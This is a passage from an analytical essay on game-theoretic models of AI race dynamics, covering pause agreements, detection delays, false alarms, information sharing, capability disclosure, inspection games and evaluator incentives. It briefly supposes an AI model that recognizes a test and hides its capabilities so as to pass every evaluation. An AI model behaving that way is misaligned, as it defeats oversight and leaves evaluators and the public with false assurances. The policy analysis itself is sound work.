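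Greater danger can also undermine deterrence. Gan runs the model with the risks from the scenario it is based on, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. The leader would then rather stay paused than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, danger above the upper cutoff is enough by itself to deter a firm from racing ahead. Gan's countries also care about who ends up in control, and a country might want control badly enough to accept the danger.

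### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each advance at full speed until they decide to stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes from pushing the technology to a level that nobody has reached before, so it ends when both firms have stopped, and there is no safety line to wait for. After stopping, the firms keep earning from what they have already built.

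If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will advance the technology past a certain ceiling in any equilibrium. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and the hazard rises as the technology advances. A firm whose rival has already stopped will continue until the hazard reaches 0.5, then stop too. If both firms are still racing at that point, A can predict that if it stops, B will see this and stop too, because B has no reason to go on alone. A is therefore choosing between stopping together now and racing on into greater danger, so it stops. The same reasoning works with more than two firms, since each one that stops knows the remaining firms will see it and respond.

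Fudenberg and Koh describe the ceiling as the choice of a firm that persistently and mistakenly believes its rival is about to stop. Such a firm counts the profit from pulling ahead but doesn't account for its rival's continued advance. They also find a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. In the example above, the floor and the ceiling coincide. In another of their examples, where better technology lowers the production costs of two competing manufacturers, the floor is 0.511 and the ceiling is 0.588. Firms never stop at the same moment below the ceiling, because whichever waited slightly longer could pull ahead of a rival that cannot restart.

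Perfect monitoring keeps the firms from racing forever, but the ceiling is still further than they would like to go. Suppose each firm's progress lowers the other's profit at a rate of 0.25. When both advance, their profits grow at only 0.25, so if they could bind themselves to a common stopping point, they would stop where the hazard is 0.25. Without a binding agreement, they can go on until it is 0.5.

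The result also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If crossing some level leaves a permanent background risk, stopping only prevents that risk from getting worse. Firms then have no reason to stop once a hazard has levelled off, even if it is severe, and a higher background risk makes them race for longer because they have less of a future to protect. The result also depends on stopping being permanent. If firms could restart, the threat of doing so might enforce an earlier stop, or it might sustain racing beyond the ceiling. That case resembles a real pause, since a company can restart a training run, and Fudenberg and Koh are still working on it.

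### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop takes a random time to reach the rival. The detection rate, ω, is the chance per unit of time that the news arrives, so the average delay is 1/ω. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

Their example sets the discount rate at 0.1, the hazard at 1, α at 0.5 and β at 0.25. The hazard is above 0.5 from the beginning, so if news were immediate, both firms would stop at once. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 1/0.1, or 10. Racing forever is worth 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25), or 1.18. Stopping while the rival races forever is worth the least, 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25), or 0.74, because the firm gives up its own growth and still faces the danger.

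Suppose A stops on its own and B will stop when it finds out. A's expected payoff is between 0.74 and 10, depending on how quickly B finds out, and it equals the 1.18 from racing when the detection rate is 1/15. At that rate, the average delay is 15 units of time, while a race lasts one unit on average before disaster, so B has a one in 16 chance of finding out in time. A's willingness to take this gamble depends heavily on the example's payoffs, in which stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

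Below a detection rate of 1/15, racing forever and stopping together are both equilibria. In general, the threshold is *r*α/(hazard − α + β). If the hazard doubles to 2, the threshold falls to 1/35, so greater danger again means that slower detection can be tolerated.

Above the threshold, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, but each wants the other to stop first because the last to stop keeps a lead. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. It is short when detection is fast. At a detection rate of 10, stopping second is worth about 0.63 more than stopping first, while each unit of time that both keep racing lowers their payoffs by about 7.5. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, and under some conditions on profits and danger far into the race, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to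 the detection delay.

Sustaining pacing in the deployment-lag model requires a firm to learn quickly that its rival has sped up, whereas ending a race in this model requires it to learn that its rival has slowed down. A developer therefore gains little by stopping unless its rival knows it has stopped, which gives it a reason to invite inspectors even if nobody suspects it of cheating.

### Stopping together and stopping first

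A firm may also doubt whether its rival would respond to the news at all. In the last part of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm is either rational or what Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy" type, which never stops. They measure trust by the odds that a rival is rational, meaning the chance that it is rational divided by the chance that it isn't. Odds of 1 mean a 50 per cent chance, and odds of 0.09 mean about 8 per cent.

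Rational firms now have two ways to end the race. One firm can stop first, without knowing what kind of rival it has, and hope that the rival finds out and follows. Or both can stop together at an agreed moment. Stopping together takes less trust if detection is fairly slow, because a rational partner stops without first having to learn that the other firm has. But each firm is tempted to keep racing past the agreed moment until it learns that the other has stopped. Waiting like this prolongs the danger for a while if the partner is honest, but it keeps the firm from giving up its own growth for nothing if the partner is the type that never stops.

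How much trust the firms need depends on the detection rate. At a rate of 0.5 in the example, there are three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 9 per cent | Nobody ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| About 9 to 17 per cent | Rational firms may stop together at once, or may race forever |
| Above about 17 per cent | Rational firms may stop together at once, and the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit |

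In the middle zone, agreeing on a moment to stop can work, but neither firm is willing to stop first. In the high-trust zone, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival would otherwise keep racing, so there is no equilibrium in which rational firms are certain never to stop. The chance that they never stop is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds to the actual odds. At even odds, that is (0.21/1)², or about 4 per cent. This limit covers only rational firms, and at even odds there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one firm is the type that never stops, in which case the race continues whatever the other does.

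These trust levels are far below the two-thirds that a company needed in the stag hunt at the start, again because stopping together is worth 10 and racing is worth 1.18. Even a small chance of a cooperative rival is therefore worth taking.

Faster detection makes it more attractive to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. It also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for confirmation, which makes it harder to get both firms to stop together. The next table shows what each plan is worth to a rational firm when the odds that its rival is rational are 0.09. The figures for waiting assume that a rational rival stops at the agreed moment, and those for stopping first assume that it stops when it learns that the firm has stopped.

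| Detection rate | Stop together | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When news arrives at a rate of 0.3, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop at the agreed moment does best to stop too. At 0.5, it does slightly better to wait for confirmation that the rival has stopped. But if both firms wait, neither stops and the confirmation never comes. Stopping first is also worse than racing at this rate, so in every equilibrium both firms race to disaster. At a rate of 2, stopping first is better than racing forever. These changes occur at rates of about 0.43 and 1.79, and between them the firms are worse off than they could have been with slower news.

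Even above a rate of 1.79, the improvement is modest at first. At a rate of 2, the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is about 90 per cent, and even with instant news it is 30 per cent.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If a company discounts the future at 20 per cent a year, then one unit of time in this example is half a year, and a race has an 86 per cent chance of ending in disaster within its first year. The harmful range of detection then covers average delays of about three to 14 months. Nobody has measured how quickly AI developers learn that a rival has stopped, or how likely it is that a developer would refuse to stop under any circumstances.

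The harm is also limited to a narrow band of trust. In the example, faster detection can leave racing as the only equilibrium, where stopping together was possible before, if the probability that a rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Firms that trust each other more than that don't face this problem. But the band moves with the payoffs. If the discount rate is 0.5 instead of 0.1, it runs from about 22 to 36 per cent, and one can imagine that much distrust between real companies. Improving monitoring a little might therefore do harm between rivals who badly distrust each other. It would be safer to improve it a lot, or to arrange the stop so that neither side can delay its part.

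The model represents irrationality only as a rival that never stops, but real companies might stop late, stop and restart, or race because they have badly underestimated the danger. Its rational firms also know the hazard, assign the same probability to each other being rational, and calculate exactly what waiting is worth. At a detection rate of 0.5, they are certain to race forever if the chance of a rational rival is 8.3 per cent, and they can stop together if it is 8.8 per cent. No board of directors could tell those two situations apart, so the direction of each effect is more believable than the exact threshold at which the outcome changes.

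The model probably overestimates how much trust is necessary, because stopping is permanent in it. A company that could restart after hearing nothing for a few months would lose less by trusting a reckless rival.

### False alarms

In all these models, a report that a rival has stopped or cheated is true. A real monitor can accuse an honest firm, for example because a test misread a model's capability or an evaluator misunderstood a training run. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each of two honest firms in 5 per cent of periods, and the firms use a grim trigger, so that a single flag ends their agreement forever. The chance of a period with no flag is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. Even though neither firm ever cheats, the agreement lasts about ten periods on average, or about two and a half years if a period is three months. With six firms, the average is less than four periods.

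Missing a breach does much less damage. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion (2026)* considers sellers who fix prices under monitoring that can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Cooperation under a grim trigger can then last forever, because nothing sets off the trigger while no one cheats. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company gets 4 when both hold back, 5 when it races alone and 2 when both race. Suppose it values the next period at 90 per cent of this one. Racing once gains it 1, and the agreement's collapse loses it 18 in present value, so a 6 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it.

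The classic treatment of false alarms comes from research on cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that can see the market price but not how much their rivals are selling. A low price may mean that a member has cheated, or just that demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below a set level, the firms fight a price war of fixed length, then return to cooperating. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war, and the firms know this. They still have to fight each one, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

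Temporary punishment preserves much of the value that a grim trigger loses. In the same prisoner's dilemma, the agreement would be worth 4 per period without false alarms. If each firm is falsely flagged in 5 per cent of periods, the discounted average under a grim trigger falls to 3.07. With temporary punishment, one period of racing is enough to deter cheating if the monitor always catches a real breach, and the agreement is worth 3.84. If the monitor catches only half of all breaches, the firms need two periods of racing, which lowers the value to 3.71. Poor detection therefore makes false alarms more damaging, because each one has to trigger a longer punishment.

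The firms could also wait for more than one flag before acting, a kind of leniency that people often show in laboratory games. *Looking for Bidding Teammates (2026)* analyses this for academics who secretly agree to review each other's papers. A partner who isn't assigned the other's paper may have stopped trying or just been unlucky, so each ends the arrangement only after several failures in a row. Tolerating more failures protects more honest partners, but beyond a limit set by their patience, a partner gains by quietly giving up. For the two firms above, acting only on two flags in a row against the same firm would extend the average life of the agreement from ten periods to about 210. That assumes errors are independent, and a test that wrongly flags the same model every time would still end the agreement quickly. Waiting for a second flag would also let either firm cheat once without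 punishment.

Whatever rule they choose, the firms have to agree on when a punishment begins and ends. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements (2016)* studies firms that promise to share information about security problems, and finds that cooperation can survive imperfect monitoring when everyone acts on the same public signal, even though punishments sometimes start by mistake. If two auditors disagreed about a company, as they could under the White House accord, one rival might start racing to punish it while another saw that racing as an unprovoked breach.

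A price war costs a cartel some profit, but the punishment in a pacing agreement is a race, which risks disaster. In the pacing example with a hazard of 0.7, safety catches up only after the firms pause for as long as they raced, and they won't pause for more than about a year. A race longer than that would therefore never end. A race of that length and the pause after it together carry about a 9 per cent chance of disaster, and the alarm that started the race may have been false.

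## Equilibrium models: what developers will disclose and how often to inspect them

In the models above, news about a rival arrives at a rate that neither firm chooses. Real developers decide what to tell each other and whether to allow inspections. What they disclose depends largely on who gains when a rival hears it, which differs for safety findings, threat reports and news about capability.

### Who gains when a rival learns something

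A company that shares a safety finding, such as a better test for whether a model is deceiving its users, helps a rival build a safer model. If a disaster at either company would ruin both, the company that shared the finding gains too. But it may lose some of its advantage over the rival, since customers who care about safety have less reason to prefer it and some findings also make the rival's model more useful.

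A threat report describes an attack, such as a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. The developers face the same attackers, so both usually gain if both know about the attack, but other attackers may find out as well. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) describes this trade-off for software flaws, where an update protects only the users who install it, while the announcement helps attackers work out the flaw. As AI makes searching for flaws almost free, however, attackers will find them with or without an announcement. A defender's only head start is then the period when it has a newer model than the attacker. If that is right, secrecy protects less than it used to, and developers have more reason to warn each other quickly.

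A developer has the most reason to keep quiet about its capabilities, since a rival that learns a method works can copy it. Helping a rival catch up can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states competing over risky technology and finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a bargain in which a leader shares some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps develop civilian nuclear power in states that have given up nuclear weapons. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. If the gap is too large, the leader has no need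 to offer anything.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have a single agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but their reasons for honouring it differ for each type of information.

### Free-riding on other companies' reports

The nearest thing to a theory of sharing safety findings comes from computer security, where the US government encouraged companies to set up centres for exchanging reports of attacks and ways to stop them. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two members of such a centre. Each decides how much to spend on security, and the share of its security work that it passes on also protects the other.

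Suppose each firm would spend 100 on safety work if it received nothing from its partner, and each shares half of its work. In the simplest version of the model, a firm cuts its own spending by the value of what it receives, so each spends about 67 and receives work worth about 33. Sharing therefore reduces each firm's spending by about a third but makes neither firm safer.

In other versions of the model, sharing information changes the level of safety. Gordon and colleagues give a formula in which shared information multiplies the effect of a firm's own spending. Under it, a firm that stands to lose 100 from a breach spends 9 and has a 10 per cent chance of a breach. If it receives information worth 3, it cuts its spending to 4, and the chance falls to 5 per cent. In another of their examples, the firm cuts its spending by slightly more than the information makes up for, and the chance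 rises from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is better off in both cases because its savings exceed any increase in its expected loss. In an AI disaster, much of the loss would fall on other people, who get none of the savings.

The larger problem is that neither firm wants to share. In the simplest version, if A stops sharing its work while B continues, B has to spend 100 to protect itself. Half of that reaches A, which can cut its own spending from 67 to 50. A therefore gains by withholding, even though it doesn't benefit from B's misfortunes in the model. B has the same incentive, and Gordon and colleagues find that when firms choose how much to share, they share nothing. Each then spends 100, and both would have been better off with an enforced agreement.

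In the simplest version, the shared danger from AI gives A no reason to share. A would want B to be safe, but B ends up with protection worth 100 whether A helps or not. Fear of a rival's accident is a reason to share only if the rival would use the help to become safer, rather than just to spend less.

Gordon and colleagues propose that the centre charge each member the others' actual losses minus their average losses if everyone shared fully. A firm that withheld a useful report would then pay for the extra losses this caused the others. To set the charges, the centre has to know each member's potential losses and how that member's spending affects the chance of a breach. Nobody has comparable figures for AI accidents. Because developers deal with each other repeatedly, they could instead stop sharing with a company that never contributes, though that company may have had no incidents to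 report.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Firms compete on price, and customers buy more from a firm if they think its products are secure. When one firm shares what it knows, customers have more confidence in the other firm too. But reports can leak and drive customers away from the firm that wrote them. In equilibrium, the firms share some but not all of what they know, and when one firm shares more, the other also shares more and spends more on security. Sharing and spending are therefore complements, whereas in the earlier model one replaced the other.

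Firms gain most from sharing when their products are close substitutes, because improving security lets them avoid cutting prices. An antitrust authority might object to this effect on prices. Large firms also gain more than small ones. If firms join one after another, the first firm's commitment leads both to share more than they would if they chose simultaneously, which suggests asking a large developer to commit first.

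All this depends on customers' confidence spreading from one firm to the next. Gal-Or and Ghose find that if a firm's sharing instead reduced demand for its rival's product, neither would share anything. They also assume that the first reports attract more demand than leaks destroy, so their model can explain how much firms share but doesn't show that they will start. AI developers' commercial incentive to share depends on whether customers treat an accident at one company as evidence about the whole industry or switch to a competitor. Customers probably do some of both, and a developer that expects them to switch has little commercial reason to help its rivals.

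### Knowing where rivals stand

Information about capability affects how hard developers race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster and every team's utility is 0.

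If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters a lot, so a team gains relatively little by taking fewer safety precautions.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to reduce its safety to 0.3, for an average payoff of 0.3. If it loses, it gets half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking it. The leader therefore accepts a 40 per cent chance of disaster to keep its lead.

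If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams choose more safety because they expect to win anyway, and weak teams gamble. If teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose the same level. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
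| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than the alternatives, in which teams know only their own capability or everyone's. Either alternative can be the more dangerous of the two. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means that both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is dangerous if the teams are close, however strong they are. As μ rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so public knowledge becomes relatively more dangerous. Lower enmity makes public knowledge relatively safer, because a trailing team that wouldn't much mind losing is little threat to a leader that can see the gap.

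Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. When enmity is 1 and μ is 2, and no team knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent with five teams, compared with zero with two.

In this model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which luck also matters. A race is decisive, in their terms, when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In their formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6, and 98 per cent when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because giving up the same amount of safety improves a state's chances more.

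When capabilities are public, states that are far apart in capability see that there is little to compete over, but states that are close see that a small sacrifice of safety could win the race. In the paper's main illustration, where enmity is 0.9, publicity makes disaster less likely than private knowledge does when decisiveness is below about 6, and more likely when it is above. Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, but someone who thinks a lead of a few months would be permanent should worry about publishing capabilities, and someone who thinks luck or imitation usually closes such gaps should favour it.

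Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, the United States could see that it was slightly behind and sped up its own programme. In the same year, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the country was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the Americans discovered the mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These examples were chosen to illustrate the model, so they can't test it. The missile race also involved bluffing, which the model leaves out because its players know the true odds even when they are uncertain about a rival's capability.

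The paper also considers accidents by the loser. Suppose that enmity is 1, neither side knows its capability, and the loser's safety affects the chance of disaster as much as the winner's does. Each side then chooses half the safety it would if only the winner's mattered, unless it would have had more than enough incentive to be fully safe in that case. Caution still reduces its chance of winning by the same amount, but now does only half as much to prevent a disaster. AI developers may already be in this position, since a model can cause an accident during testing whether or not its developer is ahead.

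These results seem to conflict with the pacing models, in which late news about a rival destroyed agreements, but the players use information differently in the two settings. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other, so information only helps them compete. In a pacing agreement, firms use information to detect and punish a breach. Rivals therefore need to know whether a developer has kept its promise, but may be safer without knowing exactly how capable its models are. An embedded evaluator could confirm that a developer is below an agreed limit without publishing how far below, although any such confirmation reveals something about capability.

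Another approach is to reduce the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds to Armstrong's model a pledge that the winner will donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, μ is 2, capabilities are public, and each team values the chosen causes four-fifths as much as keeping the money. If they pledge half the prize, the chance of disaster falls from 42 to 25 per cent, and both teams expect to be better off. Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. But the firms have to trust the winner to pay, and a company that had won such a race might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings to enforce the pledge.

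### When silence looks like an admission

Customers and rivals can also draw conclusions from a company's silence. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't lie about them. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

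Suppose five developers each have a different safety grade, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and nobody outside knows which developer has which. If all are silent, customers assume each is average, a 3. The developers with grades 4 and 5 can do better by publishing. The average among those still silent is then 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes, and after that the one with a 2. Only the worst developer is left, and customers can infer its grade from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked among AI developers, an agreement wouldn't need to require disclosure, only to make sure that published claims were true.

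Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the result. All eight are doubtful for AI:

| What unravelling assumes | How it can fail among AI developers |
|---|---|
| Quality varies along a single dimension | A model can be hard to misuse but prone to deceive its users |
| Sellers know their own quality and buyers don't | A developer may not know what its model can do |
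| Disclosure costs nothing | Reports take staff time, and opposing lawyers read them |
| Sellers don't respond strategically to each other | A rival may race harder after reading a report |
| Buyers will pay something for any improvement | Some customers care only about price and capability |
| Buyers are alike | A hospital and a games studio worry about different failures |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Few customers notice that a report is missing |
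| Buyers know how quality is distributed | Nobody knows how safe frontier models are as a group |

Even a small cost stops the process early. If publishing costs the equivalent of 0.6 of a grade, the developers with a 1 and a 2 both stay silent, because the one with a 2 would gain only half a grade by distinguishing itself from the one with a 1.

Ignorance may matter more. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that disclosure stays partial when some sellers don't know their own quality, because sellers with bad news can hide among them, as *Certification Design with Common Values* explains. Suppose that half of all developers haven't run a particular test and that the five grades are equally common. The average grade among silent developers is then about 2.6, so developers that scored 1 or 2 keep quiet. A developer that published a list of its planned tests before running them could no longer hide bad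 results this way.

A duty to publish results can discourage companies from investigating. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that studies side effects less thoroughly because it would have to disclose whatever it found. An agreement that requires developers to publish dangerous-capability results should therefore also specify which tests they must run. Bad news about one company can also reduce demand for the whole industry's products. That is why no cigarette manufacturer wanted to publicize the long-term harm of smoking, even though some brands were less harmful than others.

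AI developers' behaviour has not looked much like unravelling. If customers reliably punished silence, developers would have had a reason to become more open. *Silent Revision* (2026) notes that twelve developers published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. But it also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which regularly scores developers' openness and shows a decline after an initial improvement. It also cites a non-profit monitor that records changes to company policies, including some that the companies did not announce.

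Successful unravelling can also do harm. In an example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it to a potential attacker. The AI has good reason to do so when the defender is strong, so the attacker infers from silence that the defender is weak, and attacks. On average, the defender would have been better off if the AI had committed in advance to say nothing. An evaluator free to announce that one developer is far ahead would expose the others in the same way. A standing rule against commenting on any developer's capability would avoid this, but only if the evaluator kept to it when a developer asked for an exception.

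### The inspection game

Because developers can profit from withholding information, an agreement also needs inspectors. Inspections are expensive, and in the 1960s mathematicians working on arms control began to study how often to inspect. Suppose that a developer gains 10 from an undetected breach and loses 40 if it is caught. An inspection costs the inspector 1 and always finds any breach, and catching one is worth 10 to the inspector. The table gives the inspector's payoff first.

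| | Developer complies | Developer breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −1, 0 | 9, −40 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |

If the inspector always inspected, the developer would comply, and the inspections would waste money. If the inspector then stopped, the developer would breach, and inspections would be worthwhile again. So in the only equilibrium, the inspector randomizes whether to inspect and the developer randomizes whether to comply.

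Let *p* be the chance of an inspection. A breach is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* to the developer on average, or 10 − 50*p*. Compliance is worth 0, so the developer is willing to do either only if *p* is 20 per cent. Let *q* be the chance of a breach. An inspection is worth 10*q* − 1, so the inspector is willing to go or stay only if *q* is 10 per cent. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects 20 per cent of the time and the developer breaches 10 per cent of the time. (No board would decide by rolling dice. The 10 per cent can also describe the share of developers that breach, or the inspector's uncertainty about one developer.)

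If the penalty doubles to 80, a breach is worth 10 − 90*p*, so the inspection rate falls to about 11 per cent. The breach rate stays at 10 per cent because the penalty isn't part of the inspector's calculation. The heavier penalty discourages breaches at first, but with fewer to find, the inspector inspects less often, until breaching is just worth the risk again. Inspectors therefore catch fewer breaches, and the share of periods with an undetected breach rises from 8 to almost 9 per cent. The political scientist George Tsebelis made the same argument about crime and policing in 1989.

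In this equilibrium, the breach rate falls only if the inspector has more reason to inspect. Either halving the cost of an inspection or doubling the value of catching a breach lowers the rate to 5 per cent. This is another reason to use embedded evaluators, besides how quickly they can report, because an evaluator who already has a desk and a login can carry out one more inspection at little extra cost. If an inspection cost 0.2 instead of 1, the breach rate would be 2 per cent.

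The penalty matters again if the inspector can commit to a rate in advance. Suppose an agreement fixes inspections at 21 per cent and a public lottery chooses the dates. The developer's expected payoff from a breach is then −0.5, so it always complies. If the penalty is raised to 80, a rate of 12 per cent is enough, which reduces inspections by nearly half without allowing any breaches.

Commitment also reduces the inspector's average loss. Suppose an undetected breach does 10 units of damage, so catching one is worth 10. In the original equilibrium, the inspector loses an average of 1 per period, whether through inspection costs or damage. If it commits to an inspection rate of 21 per cent, it loses 0.21. But a successful programme never finds anything. After two years of clean reports, somebody will propose to save money by inspecting less, and if the developer expects that proposal to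 succeed, it no longer faces a committed inspector. The agreement should therefore set the number of inspections and require that they be paid for in advance.

The result that penalties don't reduce breaches holds only if the inspector tracks the breach rate accurately and cuts back as soon as inspections stop being worthwhile, and the developer notices. Real inspectors have annual budgets, so they may not adjust that quickly, and companies may respond to a severe penalty regardless of the odds of being caught. Laboratory experiments can test how people behave. Under a safety agreement, someone also has to impose the loss of 40, and a threat to start racing may not be credible, as in Gan's model.

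### Tests that miss what they look for

The inspector in this game always recognizes a breach, but a test of an AI model can miss a dangerous capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, orders tests by the level of danger they can detect. Each level has its own test sensitivity, which is the chance that testers who ignore any tests for greater dangers detect that the AI model can reach that level. Testers can therefore underestimate the danger, and the paper models how this error changes as AI becomes more capable.

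Suppose a model's danger is rated from level 1 to level 5. Tests for the first three levels succeed 90 per cent of the time, but testers have had less practice with the worst dangers, so the level-4 test succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the level-5 test 30 per cent. Testers use the highest level that tests positive as their estimate. The average estimate is 2.9 for a model at level 3 and 3.9 for a model at level 5. The average estimate rises by 1 while the danger rises by 2, so testers would underestimate how fast the danger was growing.

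If an agreement requires a pause at level 4, these testers would miss 35 per cent of the models at level 5. With the original penalty of 40, the inspection rate needed to deter a breach rises from 20 to 31 per cent, because only 65 per cent of inspections succeed. If the inspector can't commit, the breach rate also rises, from 10 to about 15 per cent. If a test succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, more frequent inspections wouldn't deter a breach, because the developer would gain by breaching even if inspectors came every day.

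The calculation assumes the tests are independent, which overstates how much they would detect together. A model that recognizes a test and hides its capabilities might pass all of them. A developer can also make a weak test weaker, for example by giving evaluators too little time or an older version of the model.

### Who chooses the evaluator

An evaluator may also prefer not to find anything. Suppose catching a breach brings it a better reputation, worth 10, but loses it the developer's contract, worth 12. It won't look even if looking is free, so the developer can breach at will. Dranove and Jin describe this conflict of interest in credit-rating agencies, which collect fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. They also mention vehicle emissions inspectors, who may pass a failing car because a reputation for leniency attracts customers.

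A developer that can choose which evaluation results to publish can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that 30 per cent of models are unsafe, and that an evaluator passes 20 per cent of the unsafe ones and 90 per cent of the safe ones. A model that has passed a single evaluation has about a 9 per cent chance of being unsafe. If the developer instead hires three evaluators, whose errors are independent, and publishes one pass if it gets any, the chance is about 17 per cent. The public sees the same certificate in both cases. If developers had to register each evaluation before it began, the register would show that results were missing. The White House accord has no common auditor, so a company could also look for an auditor with an easy method before hiring one.

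Competition between evaluators can make this worse, since a strict one loses business to a lenient one. Reputation offers limited protection. The studies that Dranove and Jin review suggest that buyers may take a long time to distinguish honest mistakes from favours, and that a certifier can build trust with accurate reports and exploit it later. One study of rating agencies finds that reputation is enough to keep them honest only if a large part of their income comes from rating simple assets. Frontier models are complex, and an evaluator might have only four or five possible clients.

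Having a government pay the evaluators removes the direct conflict, but it matters what the government pays for. In "Both Eyes Open" (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han model private regulators who can invest in better ways of detecting unsafe behaviour. Companies and regulators both adopt whatever strategies have worked well. If regulators earn a bounty for each violation they catch, investing in detection stops being profitable, because companies learn to behave safely when their regulator is good, and a good regulator then has nothing to catch. "Both Eyes Open" recommends paying regulators at all times, unless they are found to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

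This ties the evaluator's income to its mistakes, but somebody else has to discover the mistakes. If developers nearly always comply, the evaluator also has few violations to miss and can save money by not checking. The sponsor could deal with both problems by planting violations. Suppose it pays an evaluator 20 per assignment, secretly gives it a model with a known dangerous capability in one assignment out of five, and withholds the fee if the evaluator fails to report the capability. Skipping a check saves the evaluator 1 but costs it 4 on average, so it checks every time, even if no developer ever cheats. The planted models would have to be indistinguishable from real ones, so a frontier developer would probably have to build them, and that developer would then know what its own evaluators were looking for.

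## Models of developers who learn, imitate and misjudge

In the calculations so far, companies and inspectors always choose the option with the higher expected payoff, however small the difference. In the stag hunt, a company that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival holding back always races, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and holding back has one of 2.4. A real board could easily get that comparison wrong, though it would rarely misjudge a difference as large as that between 4 and 0. It might also misjudge how carefully its rivals think, copy whatever a successful rival did, or underestimate the danger. Researchers have modelled each of these habits, and in the stag hunt most of them make racing more likely.

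### Companies that sometimes choose wrong

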